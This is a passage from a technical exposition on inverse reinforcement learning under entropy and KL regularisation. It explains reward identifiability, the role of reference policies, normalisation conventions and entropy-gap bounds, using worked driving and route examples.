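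For a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature, Skalse shows that the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The policy also determines the reward's scale, because scaling changes how often the agent picks its second choice. Doubling the original driver's rewards, for example, would raise the bridge's share from 75% to 90%. A perfectly optimal driver would always take the bridge, which would reveal much less about the reward, since that behaviour fits any reward under which the bridge route is better, by whatever margin.

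An observer can therefore rank every way of driving through this network according to the driver's own preferences, without learning V. Always taking the bridge is worth 0.55 more than choosing by coin flip in all four columns of the table. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves more generally that the difference in value between two policies is the same under every consistent reward, as long as the environment and the discount factor don't change. Someone who only wants to compare policies can use log π as the reward.

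But this reassurance holds only if the reference is right. Changing the reference adds a term to the reward that is usually not potential shaping, because it differs between actions in the same state. This term can reverse the ranking of policies, as the lopsided reference did for the expert's four routes.

### Two discount factors, or two environments

The last row of the table shows how observing behaviour under a second discount factor can narrow the set of possible rewards. If the driver becomes less patient and γ falls to 0.5, the bridge's share rises to 82% under the original reward and to nearly 100% under the bridge-lover's, but falls to 8% under the bridge-hater's. The shares differ because shaping cancels only for the discount factor it uses.

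The observer can calculate two reward differences from the two shares. Let D be the immediate reward for driving to the bridge minus that for the direct road, and let F be the reward for the leg from the bridge to work minus that for a step spent at work. The log-odds of choosing the bridge are D + γF, which is 1.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 at γ = 0.5. Solving these two equations gives the correct values, F = −1 and D = 2.

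Cao and colleagues prove in general that if an observer knows the policies of two soft-optimal agents with the same reward, and the agents' discount factors or environments differ enough, then at most one reward fits both, up to an additive constant. They differ enough when no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, is potential shaping in both settings. This condition usually holds if different actions lead to sufficiently different states, because there are two unknown functions of the state and one equation for each state and action.

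The three-state trip falls just short of it. The driver never returns home, so adding 100 to the rewards for both roads out of home doesn't change behaviour at either discount factor. The two observations determine which road is better and by how much, but not how the rewards at home compare with those at work.

The two settings must also differ substantially if the data are noisy. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds causes an error of 0.125 in F. With 0.9 and 0.85, the same error causes an error of 1, which is as large as F itself. Cao and colleagues describe this in terms of how well-conditioned the linear equations are, and warn that estimated policies always contain some error.

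A deadline can replace a second environment. An agent with ten steps left behaves differently from the same agent with two steps left, so if its reward doesn't change with time, each step provides a new observation. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kim and colleagues (2021), show that if each move has only one possible outcome, the agent can wait at its starting point, and it can reach every state within d moves, then a horizon of at least d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant. The observer must also know the reward for the final state.

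### The reference policy stays hidden

None of this separates what the driver wants from what the driver is used to. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that the exchange rule also holds over many steps and leaves the value function unchanged, so an agent with reward r and reference μ behaves exactly like one with a plain entropy bonus and the reward r + β log μ. Because the rule doesn't involve the discount factor or where the roads lead, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every city and with any degree of patience, as long as the reference policy and the temperature stay the same.

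An observer who applies the two-environment theorem to such an agent recovers the sum r + β log μ, up to a constant. Observing more environments improves the estimate of this sum but does not separate r from β log μ. On the three-state trip, behaviour under the two discount factors implied that the road to the bridge had a lead of D = 2. A driver with a lead of only 1 and a habit of taking the bridge on 73% of trips would show the same shares, 75% and 82%, because the habit adds log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, to the inferred lead.

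The theorem provides a limited check on the model, because it may turn out that no reward fits both policies. If the agent's habit differed between the two cities, the observer might find that no reward fits, a sign that the model is wrong. But a stable habit always passes this check, so a successful fit is no evidence that the agent has a uniform reference.

If the reward depends only on the state, so that r(s, a) is just r(s), it can be separated from the reference once two environments have fixed the sum R(s, a) = r(s) + β log μ(a|s) up to a constant. The probabilities μ(a|s) add up to one, so Σ exp(R(s, a)/β) over the actions equals exp(r(s)/β), apart from a constant factor. This gives r, and subtracting r from R gives the reference. The assumption suits a driver who cares only about which roads to be on, but if a driver dislikes left turns, this method would treat that preference as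 habit.

### Two temperatures

Changing the temperature separates reward from reference directly, because the temperature multiplies only one of them in r + β log μ. For a choice between two actions, the log-odds are

L = (reward difference)/β + log(reference odds).

If an observer sees the same agent at two known temperatures, β₁ and β₂, subtracting one equation from the other removes the reference:

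reward difference = (L₁ − L₂) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The earlier driver, who prefers the highway by 1 and has a habit of taking it 80% of the time, takes it on 92% of trips at β = 1. So does a driver with no habit and a preference of 2.39. At β = 2, the habitual driver still takes it on 87% of trips, while the driver with no habit takes it on only 77%. The habitual driver's unrounded shares at the two values of β have log-odds of 2.386 and 1.886. From these, the formula gives a reward difference of 0.5/0.5 = 1 and reference odds of 4 to 1.

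Over many steps there is an extra difficulty, since the value function also changes with temperature and the observer knows neither version. The consistent-set formula holds at both temperatures with the same r and μ. Subtracting one from the other, and writing U for V₂ − V₁, gives

(β₁ − β₂) log μ(a|s) = β₁ log π₁(a|s) − β₂ log π₂(a|s) + γE[U(s′)] − U(s).

Let β₁ be the higher temperature. This equation then has the same form as the one for a soft-optimal policy μ with an entropy bonus, where the temperature is β₁ − β₂, the reward is β₁ log π₁ − β₂ log π₂, and the value function is U. Only μ and U are unknown, and the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, so there is only one possible reference policy μ. The observer can compute μ and then recover the reward up to potential shaping. A second environment that meets Cao and colleagues' condition reduces the remaining ambiguity to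 a constant.

The temperatures, or at least their ratio β₂/β₁, must be known, because any guess at the ratio other than 1 yields a reward and a reference that fit both policies perfectly. For a single choice, though, knowing which temperature is lower is enough to tell which action the agent prefers, because the preferred action becomes more likely as the temperature falls.

An engineer who trains a soft-optimal agent sets β and can retrain the agent with another value. An experimenter can't set β for a person, but doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature, so an experimenter who pays for each choice could double the payments instead. However, this doubles only the part of the reward that the experimenter controls. Doubling a driver's fare, for example, doesn't double the driver's fear of bridges. The reference must also stay the same, which is doubtful if it represents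 habit and the higher payments last long enough to form a new one.

### Conventions that pick one reward

Often there is only one environment and one temperature, so the researcher has to choose V. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) write in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no consensus on how to choose. Any rule that always picks exactly one reward from the consistent set is a normalisation. Setting V = 0 is one such rule, and it gives the relative reward.

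The oldest of the others comes from economics, where researchers who study sequences of choices assume that each option carries a random shock, such as a passing mood, that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, this model produces exactly the same behaviour as an entropy bonus. An observer therefore can't tell the two apart from any record of choices, and results about one carry over to the other.

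Economists then choose one action in each state, the reference action or anchor, and set its reward to zero. (The reference action belongs to the observer's bookkeeping and has nothing to do with the agent's reference policy μ.) In John Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance the anchor is replacing the engine. With r(s, a₀) = 0, the consistent-set formula for the anchor a₀ becomes

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − β log [π(a₀|s)/μ(a₀|s)],

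where E now averages over the states that follow a₀. This equation is linear in V and has one solution, and V fixes the reward of every other action. Kang gives the proof, which is due to Magnac and Thesmar, and stresses that the anchor is a normalisation rather than a restriction: it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the environment where the observer collected the data. The rule does claim, however, that the anchor is worth the same in every state, which may be false. Replacing an engine might cost more in winter.

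*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor to an average. The researcher picks a policy ν and requires that the reward, averaged over ν's actions in each state, equal a chosen number g(s). If ν always takes one action, this is the same as the anchor. If ν is uniform and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The paper proves that, for each such rule, exactly one of the rewards that fit the behaviour satisfies it, and shows how to compute that reward. With β = 1 and an entropy bonus, the researcher estimates the agent's policy π by classification, then uses regression to estimate the long-run value of each action when ν is followed afterwards and log π(a|s) − g(s) serves as a temporary reward. The recovered reward for an action is its value minus the average value of ν's actions in that state, plus g(s).

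The paper also bounds the error from each of the two estimates. In its experiments, the method recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier anchor-based method, and stayed accurate as the number of actions grew. Anchor-based methods do badly when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, because they then have few examples to learn from.

Skalse arrives at the same rule, with g = 0, for a different purpose. To measure how far apart two rewards are, he first removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. One way he does this is by subtracting the value of a fixed policy, which leaves a reward that averages zero under that policy in every state. He then divides the result by its size to remove the scale. The distances computed this way give upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct.

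In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny and colleagues choose, from all the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour, the one with the lowest mean square over the states and actions the expert visits in the long run. There is always exactly one such reward. Since adding a constant is a form of shaping, this reward must average zero over the expert's visits, so a positive value marks a step that is better than the expert's long-run average.

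The paper proves that converting the estimated policy into a reward increases the error by at most a logarithmic factor. It also bounds how fast the error shrinks with more data, which depends on how smoothly the Q-values vary and on the number of dimensions in the state. With four dimensions and a smoothness of 2 on the paper's scale, the squared error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of observed steps. For rewards with a fixed shaping term, a lower bound with the same exponent shows that no method can do much better. The paper describes its chosen reward as a canonical representative and says that choosing it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The method also requires an expert who keeps returning to the same states. In the three-state trip, the expert ends up staying at work, so the least-squares rule ignores home and the bridge.

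Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average over the whole consistent set. Because the set is infinite, they first restrict it to rewards whose values and advantages (Q − V) stay within fixed bounds. They don't bound the rewards themselves because they show that doing so gives some policies more weight than others before any data arrive. If the expert's policy reaches every state, the average of the remaining rewards, called the centroid, is log π(a|s), up to a positive scale and a constant. V averages to zero because the bounds let it range equally far above and below zero, so only the log-probability remains. The centroid is thus the absolute reward, derived here without a reference policy.

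The table applies each rule to a single choice with β = 1, for the driver who takes the highway 73% of the time. The two rewards always differ by 1.

| Rule | Highway | Back road | Meaning of zero | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reward, coin-flip reference | 0.38 | −0.62 | The agent takes the action as often as the reference does | All states have the same value |
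| Reference action | 1 | 0 | As good as the back road | The anchor is worth the same in every state |
| Fixed average, uniform ν | 0.5 | −0.5 | As good as a random action | The average reward in each state is known |
| Least squares | 0.27 | −0.73 | As good as the expert's average step | Small rewards are more plausible |
| Centroid | −0.31 | −1.31 | None, since the constant is arbitrary | Positive and negative values are equally plausible |

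Some researchers prefer a rule that reflects a belief about the task. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, which adds a free function of the state at every time step. They look for the consistent reward that changes least often, and give an algorithm that finds one exactly in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible. Both rules favour simple explanations, which may or may not be correct for a particular agent.

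### Why a unique reward can still be false

A normalisation selects one of many rewards that fit the data equally well, so the data can't confirm that the selection is correct. A wrong selection can lead to wrong predictions when something changes, such as the driver's patience. On the three-state trip, suppose an observer sees only the patient driver, with γ = 0.9. The bridge and work offer one action each, so the relative reward, the reference action and the zero average all give those actions a reward of zero. All three rules then predict that an impatient driver would still take the bridge on 75% of trips. The correct figure is 82%, because the second leg has a reward of −1, which an impatient driver discounts more heavily.

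In a more drastic case from Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, the expert moves around a 10 × 10 grid with four arrow actions and one for staying put. In the new environment, every arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction. The policies they obtain from the centroid tend to repeat the expert's actions, pressing right where the expert pressed right, although this now leads left. An expert who had been heading for a particular square would press left instead. Because V = 0, the centroid assigns reward to the action itself and none to the place it used to lead to.

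A normalisation becomes informative when its number is measured rather than chosen. If the observer knows from toll records that the second leg costs 1, then using −1 instead of zero gives the correct prediction, 82%. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests a medical version, which takes the average reward for each state from records of patients' outcomes under standard care. But a measured toll determines only the value of being on the bridge. The remaining lead of 2 for the road to the bridge could be a preference or partly a habit, depending on the reference policy, which none of these rules determines.

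## How much entropy the reference policy needs

An observer can report a relative reward without naming the reference policy if that policy is close enough to uniform for the difference not to matter. High entropy only partly guarantees this, although entropy seems like the natural measure of closeness. When there are many actions, the entropy must be extremely close to its maximum to guarantee anything about each action.

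### The error from a non-uniform reference

Take a single choice among n actions. The relative reward is β log[π(a)/μ(a)], and the absolute reward is β log[nπ(a)], because a uniform reference gives every action probability 1/n. Subtracting the second from the first gives

relative reward − absolute reward = −β log(nμ(a)).

The expert's policy π cancels, so the difference depends only on the temperature β and the reference policy μ. The number nμ(a) is the ratio of the reference's probability of taking action a to the probability under uniform random choice. The relative reward is 0.69β too low for an action the reference takes twice as often as chance, and 0.69β too high for one it takes half as often as chance.

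If the relative and absolute rewards differed by the same amount for every action, comparisons between actions would not change. But the difference, −β log(nμ(a)), is the same for every action only if μ is uniform, in which case it is zero. No other reference policy gives the absolute reward exactly, even up to a constant, so the error can at best be small.

### What a small entropy gap guarantees

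The entropy gap is the amount by which the reference's entropy falls short of the maximum:

log n − H(μ) = log n + Σ μ(a) log μ(a) = Σ μ(a) log(nμ(a)).

The last expression is KL(μ‖uniform), by the identity given earlier. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) state that identity for a family of divergences in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*. A reference that takes the highway 80% of the time, for example, has a gap of 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 ≈ 0.19.

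The error in the relative reward is −β log(nμ(a)). The entropy gap is the average of log(nμ(a)) over actions drawn from the reference policy μ. An action that the reference policy almost never takes has almost no weight in this average, even though its error is the largest.

Pinsker's inequality turns the gap into a statement about how many actions can have a large error. It concerns the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. The inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. (Van Erven and Harremoës define the distance as twice this, so their formula looks different.)

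Now consider the actions that the reference underweights by a factor of k or more, meaning that μ(a) is at most 1/(kn). Suppose they make up a share f of all actions. The uniform policy gives this set probability f, and the reference gives it at most f/k. The difference can't exceed the total variation distance, so

f (1 − 1/k) ≤ √(gap/2).

With a gap of 0.001, at most 4.5% of actions can be underweighted by a factor of 2, and at most 2.5% by a factor of 10.

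For small gaps there is a better bound, which also shows where the entropy gap fails. The numbers nμ(a) − 1 add up to zero, so subtracting them inside the sum changes nothing:

gap = (1/n) Σ c(nμ(a)), where c(x) = x log x − x + 1.

The function c is zero at x = 1 and positive everywhere else, so every action adds to the gap unless the reference takes it with probability 1/n. An action underweighted by a factor of k or more adds at least c(1/k)/n. The share of such actions is therefore at most the gap divided by c(1/k), where c(1/2) = 0.153 and c(1/10) = 0.670.

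| Entropy gap | Underweighted twofold: Pinsker | Underweighted twofold: sum bound | Underweighted tenfold: Pinsker | Underweighted tenfold: sum bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 2.5% | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 6.5% | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 65% | 25% | 15% |

As x falls to zero, c(x) rises only to 1, so an action that the reference policy never takes adds just 1/n to the gap, even though its error is infinite.

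### One action in a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and the reference policy takes one of them with probability one in a billion and the other 999 with equal probability. Its entropy is 6.9068, which is more than 99.98% of the maximum, 6.9078.

An expert who chooses uniformly at random among 1,000 actions has an absolute reward of zero for every action. Suppose the reference policy takes one of these actions with probability 0.000000001 and the others equally often. The rare action then gets a relative reward of β log(0.001/0.000000001) = β log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8β, and each of the others gets about −0.001β. The indifferent expert therefore appears to prefer the rare action to all the others. If an engineer trains a new agent on this relative reward with an ordinary entropy bonus at the same temperature, the agent takes the rare action 99.9% of the time.

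The relative reward can also have the wrong sign. If an expert takes the rare action once in a million choices and each of the others equally often the rest of the time, the expert is avoiding the rare action, and its absolute reward is −6.9β. But its relative reward is +6.9β, the highest of any action, because the expert still takes it a thousand times more often than the reference policy does.

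*Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness of entropy in exploration. Its agent explores an environment before anyone has chosen a reward, and has to collect enough data to plan for whatever reward comes later. In an environment without randomness, that means trying every action in every state at least once. The paper points out that entropy can stay high while the probability of one state-action pair goes to zero, which makes the time needed to see every pair enormous. Seeing all of 1,000 actions takes about 7,500 draws on average if they are equally likely, but about a billion with the reference policy above.

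Their remedy is to maximise Rényi entropy, a family of measures indexed by order, with ordinary entropy at order 1. At low orders the measure falls more steeply as a probability approaches zero, so an agent maximising it has more incentive to try neglected actions. This helps train an agent to explore, but it doesn't fix the test of a reference policy. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the divergence from uniform never falls as the order rises, so it is never larger at a low order than at order 1. If a policy never takes one of 1,000 actions and takes the rest equally often, the divergence is log(1000/999), or about 0.001 again, at every order.

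### Actions the reference never takes

If the rare action's probability shrinks further, its apparent reward grows without limit while the gap hardly changes. If the probability reaches zero, an expert who ever takes the action gets an infinite relative reward for it. If the expert never takes it either, the ratio is 0/0. Van Erven and Harremoës set 0/0 to zero by convention when they compute divergences, but no value is more correct than any other for a reward, since every finite reward leads to the same behaviour.

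An observer can avoid infinities by mixing a little of the uniform policy into the reference. With a 1% share, no action falls below a hundredth of its chance probability, so no relative reward is more than β log 100 ≈ 4.6β too high. But the observer's choice of share then determines the indifferent expert's reward for the rare action, which is almost exactly 4.6β with a 1% share and would be 6.9β with a 0.1% share. Rudner and colleagues make a similar objection to putting a minimum on the spread of a learned reference. They argue that it would stop the KL divergence from growing without bound, but the reference would still pull the agent towards bad actions in unfamiliar states.

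### A condition that covers every action

To limit the error for every action, the condition has to hold for every action. Suppose that, for some number ε,

e^−ε ≤ nμ(a) ≤ e^ε for all a.

Then log(nμ(a)) lies between −ε and ε, so each relative reward is off by at most εβ. The errors for two actions can have opposite signs, so the difference between their relative rewards is off by at most 2εβ. Two actions therefore keep their order if their absolute rewards differ by more than 2εβ.

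The same rule has a form that needs neither the temperature nor n. The relative reward ranks action a above action b exactly when

π(a)/π(b) > μ(a)/μ(b),

that is, when the expert favours a over b more strongly than the reference does. Under the condition, the right-hand side is at most e^(2ε). With ε = 0.1, any action that the expert takes more than 1.22 times as often as another also gets a higher relative reward. The nearly uniform reference in the earlier four-route table has an ε of about 0.11, and the expert there took route A three times as often as B, so the order was safe.

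The condition also limits the error if someone trains on the relative reward as though it were absolute. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the ratio of two soft-optimal policies with the same reference as a constant times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. So if the reward is off by at most εβ everywhere, an agent trained with an entropy bonus takes each action with a probability within a factor of e^(2ε) of the expert's. For ε = 0.1, no probability is more than about 22% too high or 18% too low.

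A bound on every action implies a bound on the gap, since an average of numbers no larger than ε can't exceed ε. The reverse also holds if the gap is small enough, and the formula with c shows how small. No single action can add more than the whole gap, so c(nμ(a)) is at most n times the gap for each a. The condition therefore holds for every action whenever

gap < [1 − (1 + ε)e^−ε] / n.

The bracketed term is c(e^−ε), which is always smaller than c(e^ε), so the same threshold also applies to overweighted actions. For small ε, the bracketed term is close to ε²/2.

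With 1,000 actions, this is how small the gap must be:

| Largest error allowed for any action | ε | Sufficient entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1β | 0.1 | 0.0000047 |
| 0.5β | 0.5 | 0.00009 |
| β | 1 | 0.00026 |
| 2.3β (tenfold underweighting) | 2.3 | 0.00067 |

The threshold can't be much looser, because a reference that underweights one action by e^ε and gives the rest equal probability has a gap only slightly above the one in the table. With a thousand actions, a reference whose gap reaches log(1000/999), or about 0.001, may give one action zero probability. A gap of 0.001 is therefore useless as a guarantee for a thousand roads, though it is excellent for two, so the entropy a reference needs depends on the number of actions.

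Overweighting is easier to control, because the reference can favour one action only by taking probability from the others. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), which studies planning under uncertain transition probabilities, uses KL divergence to bound the ratio of two probabilities from above. For a reference with 1,000 actions and a gap of 0.001, this bound means that no action is more than about 23 times as likely as chance. The formula with c lowers this upper limit to 2.7 times. Neither gives a useful lower limit for this reference.

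If the observer can read the reference's probabilities directly, they can check the condition by finding the largest and the smallest. Estimating the probabilities from samples is much harder. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that seeing an outcome of probability p even once takes on the order of 1/p samples. A 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion action takes about 3 billion samples. Confirming that a reference is nearly uniform takes fewer, because every action should turn up regularly. Estimating one action's probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100 sightings, or 100,000 samples when there are 1,000 actions.

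### Temperature and the spread of rewards

How much an error of 0.7β matters depends on how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a driver with no habit gets a reward of 1 for the highway and 0 for the back road. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) uses the same two rewards in an example, where the better action has probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)). An observer compares this driver with local drivers, who take the highway 80% of the time, but doesn't mention them when reporting the result. The true reward difference between the highway and the back road is 1, but the observer reports 1 − β log 4.

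| Temperature β | Driver's trips by highway | True lead | Lead relative to local drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1 | −1.77 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | −0.39 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1 | 0.86 |

The reference is equally uneven in every row, but its effect shrinks in proportion to the temperature. Below β = 0.72, where the driver takes the highway more than 80% of the time, the observer at least ranks the routes correctly. A low temperature makes the expert more selective, so its choices reflect its preferences despite the uneven reference.

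As with the driver who always took the bridge, the drawback is less evidence about the size of the preference. At β = 0.1, the driver takes the back road about once in 22,000 trips, which is too rare for an observer with a few hundred trips to measure how strong the preference is.

Selectivity also protects only the comparisons in which the expert is selective. In the earlier example of a reference with 1,000 actions, an expert might take one of the ordinary actions 99% of the time and divide the other 1% equally among the rest. This favourite's relative reward is 6.9β, but the rare action's is 9.2β, because the expert takes the favourite about 99,000 times as often as the rare action, whereas the reference takes it about a million times as often. The expert takes the other 999 actions equally often, so their relative rewards rank them in the reverse of the reference's order.

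These cases affect how one should score a recovered reward. Chen and colleagues tested their loop-free method in six simulated tasks, measuring how well the recovered rewards correlated with the true ones in value and in rank. Neither correlation depends on the reward's scale or on an added constant, which suits rewards for which behaviour leaves both undetermined. Their method averaged 0.77 on values and 0.85 on rankings, the best of the nine methods they tried. But a correlation is also an average. If a recovered reward ranks 1,000 actions correctly except for moving the worst one to the top, the rank correlation is still 0.994, but an agent that maximises the reward will choose the worst action.

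### The average error under the expert

An observer may not care about errors on actions that hardly ever occur. But then the natural average is over the actions the expert takes, and the entropy gap averages over those the reference takes. Under the expert, the average of relative minus absolute reward is

β [ −Σ π(a) log μ(a) − log n ].

The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy of the expert's policy relative to the reference. It is large when the expert often takes actions to which the reference gives low probability. An observer who knows the reference's probabilities can estimate it by averaging −log μ(a) over the expert's recorded actions.

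For the reference with the rare action, three experts give very different averages:

- An expert who behaves like the reference has an average error of −0.001β, which is the entropy gap with a minus sign.
- One who chooses uniformly has an average error of 0.013β, about thirteen times as large in size.
- One who takes the rare action half the time has an average error of 6.9β.

So a small gap guarantees a small average error only for experts who act much like the reference policy, and there is little reason to infer a reward for an expert whose behavior is not distinctive.

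For the uniform expert, the average is β KL(uniform‖μ), which reverses the order of the two policies in the entropy gap. This divergence is more sensitive to neglected actions because it weights every action equally, however rarely the reference takes it. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) proves a bound for divergences in this direction. By this bound, the share of actions that the reference takes at most 1/N as often as the uniform expert does is no more than KL(uniform‖μ)/(log N − 1), for N above e. When N is a million, the bound is 0.1%, which matches the actual share, since the reference neglects one action in a thousand.

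The bound was developed to study whether a trained model gives enough probability to rare but good answers. The divergence is the mean of a log-ratio, while a quantity called coverage measures its tail, or how often the ratio is extreme. On a graph-reasoning task, the divergence improved steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was also the better predictor of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. Reward inference similarly depends on the tail when someone optimises the recovered reward, because optimisation favours the actions with the highest reward, however few there are.

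### What zero means

Even an accurate absolute reward may not have a meaningful zero, listed earlier as sense (b). A reward of zero here means that the expert takes the action as often as expected by chance, which doesn't indicate whether the action is good. A driver who loves both roads and a driver who hates both can each take the highway half the time, and both get a reward of zero for each road.

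Like any relative reward, the absolute reward sets the value of having the choice to zero, so it can't show whether the driver would rather have stayed at home.

The zero also depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose a driver takes the highway and the back road equally often, and the observer counts the highway's two lanes as separate actions. If the driver uses the lanes equally, the probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%. Each lane gets an absolute reward of −0.29β and the back road gets 0.41β, although the driver's behavior hasn't changed. A uniform reference over the three actions gives the highway two-thirds of the trips, so it is no longer neutral between the two roads.

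### Whose reward it is

Sense (c) was the agent's own reward, which would predict its choices elsewhere. For a soft-optimal agent with reward r and a habit μ₀, the exchange rule gives an absolute reward of r(a) + β log(nμ₀(a)), plus a constant. This reward matches r up to a constant only if the habit is uniform.

For the indifferent expert with 1,000 actions, the relative reward of 13.8β for the rare action is an artefact if the reference describes other people. If the reference describes the expert's own habit, the 13.8β is correct, because the expert has made the action a million times more frequent despite a real penalty for doing so. In that case, the absolute reward of zero is misleading.

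The condition on every action is still useful when applied to the habit μ₀. If nμ₀(a) lies between e^−ε and e^ε for every action a, the absolute reward correctly ranks any two actions whose rewards under r differ by more than 2εβ. When the temperature β is low enough, even a strong habit has little effect on the ranking. But the observer can usually inspect the reference policy and not the habit, so high entropy in the reference policy is no evidence about the habit.

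The observer sometimes knows how the agent learned its behavior. Chen and colleagues compared a uniform reference with a bell-shaped one using demonstrations from agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. The uniform reference matches those agents' training objective, so the absolute reward is a reasonable estimate of the agents' own reward, to the extent that training succeeded. Chen and colleagues ran the comparison on these tasks because they could specify where the expert actions came from. They note that nobody can verify the policies behind their recorded demonstrations of robot manipulation in the same way.

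## Choices that unfold over many steps

A reference policy can be uniform at every choice and still make some trajectories much more likely than others. This happens when some trajectories pass through more choices, or through choices with more options.

### Ten routes to work

Suppose a driver leaving home reaches a junction. The left road runs straight to work. The right road leads to a roundabout with nine exits, each of which also leads to work, so there are ten routes. A reference policy that is uniform at each choice takes the left route with probability 1/2 and each right-hand route with probability 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18. A reference policy that is uniform over routes takes each one, including the left route, with probability 1/10.

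The step-uniform policy has higher entropy at the first junction, with log 2 ≈ 0.69 compared with 0.33 for the route-uniform policy. Over whole routes, the route-uniform policy has higher entropy. It reaches the maximum of log 10 ≈ 2.30, while the step-uniform policy has log 2 + 0.5 log 9 ≈ 1.79. The step-uniform policy therefore has an entropy gap of zero at every choice but 0.51 over whole routes.

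The relative reward of a whole trajectory τ is β log[P(τ)/Q(τ)], where P(τ) and Q(τ) are its probabilities under the expert and the reference. The table gives this reward for two experts, with β = 1.

| Expert | Route | Relative to step-uniform | Relative to route-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all ten routes equally often | Left | −1.61 | 0 |
| | Each right-hand route | 0.59 | 0 |
| Chooses at random at each junction | Left | 0 | 1.61 |
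| | Each right-hand route | 0 | −0.59 |

For any expert, switching from the route-uniform to the step-uniform reference lowers the left route's reward by β log 5 and raises each right-hand route's by β log 1.8. The left route's reward therefore falls by β log 9 ≈ 2.20β relative to each right-hand route's. Under the step-uniform reference, the left route has a higher reward than a right-hand route only if the expert takes it more than nine times as often.

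The direction of travel also matters. On the way home, all ten roads leave from the same place, so the step-uniform policy gives each road a probability of 1/10, as the route-uniform policy does.

Ziebart and colleagues call this tendency of turn-by-turn models to favour routes with few forks "label bias", a term from research on labelling sequences. Their taxi data offer some evidence that a route-level model fits real drivers better. It gave trips an average log-probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for a turn-by-turn model, so a typical trip was about 2.9 times as probable under the route-level model. But their turn-by-turn model also assumed that drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it, so the treatment of forks may not explain the whole difference.

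The two kinds of randomness can lead to very different behaviour. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) compare a step-uniform walker, which picks a neighbouring point uniformly at each step, with a route-uniform walker, for which all routes of the same length between the same two points are equally likely. The step-uniform walker follows a given route with probability 1/(k₀k₁k₂…), where each k is the number of neighbours at a point along the way. The two walks are identical if every point has the same number of neighbours. On a 40 × 40 grid with a few links removed at random, the step-uniform walker visits a point with one missing link three-quarters as often as a point with none. As more links are removed, the route-uniform walker comes to spend almost all its time in one roughly circular region with no missing links.

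A third option is a uniform distribution over outcomes. Suppose the left road leads to the airport and all nine right-hand routes lead to the station. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes how to train a policy to reach each end state in proportion to a given score. It contrasts this with a policy trained with an entropy bonus, which reaches each end state in proportion to its score times the number of routes there. With equal scores, the entropy bonus sends 90% of trips to the station. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) corrects the reward by dividing each outcome's score among the routes to it. Here the correction would lower the reward of each station route by β log 9, and half the trips would go to the airport.

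### States with two actions and states with eight

For a state s with n(s) actions, the identity that links KL divergence to entropy reads

−β KL(π‖uniform) = β H(π) − β log n(s).

Galashov and colleagues describe penalizing divergence from a uniform policy as equivalent, up to a constant, to rewarding entropy. This is right if every state has the same number of actions. Otherwise, the divergence penalty subtracts an extra β log n(s) at each visit to a state s with n(s) actions. This extra penalty is 0.69β in a state with two actions and 2.08β in a state with eight.

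Suppose two roads lead from home, one to a junction with two exits and the other to a junction with eight, and every exit leads to work. There are no rewards and no discounting. The agent with the entropy bonus takes the road to the eight-exit junction 80% of the time, because it values that junction at β log 8 and the other at β log 2. The agent with the divergence penalty takes each road half the time, because it incurs no penalty if it chooses uniformly everywhere.

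*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter. The simulated agent received no external reward and moved through an arena of four rooms with food in the corners. Each step used energy, and once an agent ran out, its only remaining action was to stay put. An agent that maximised the entropy of its future actions sought out food and explored all four rooms, since running out of energy would have left it with no further choices. An agent that minimised divergence from a uniform policy died very quickly. Its penalty was zero both when it chose uniformly among nine moves and when it was dead, so it had no reason to stay alive.

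The two objectives agree again if the uniform reference covers the same fixed list of actions in every state, including death. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find this hard to justify, because the reference then includes actions the agent can't take.

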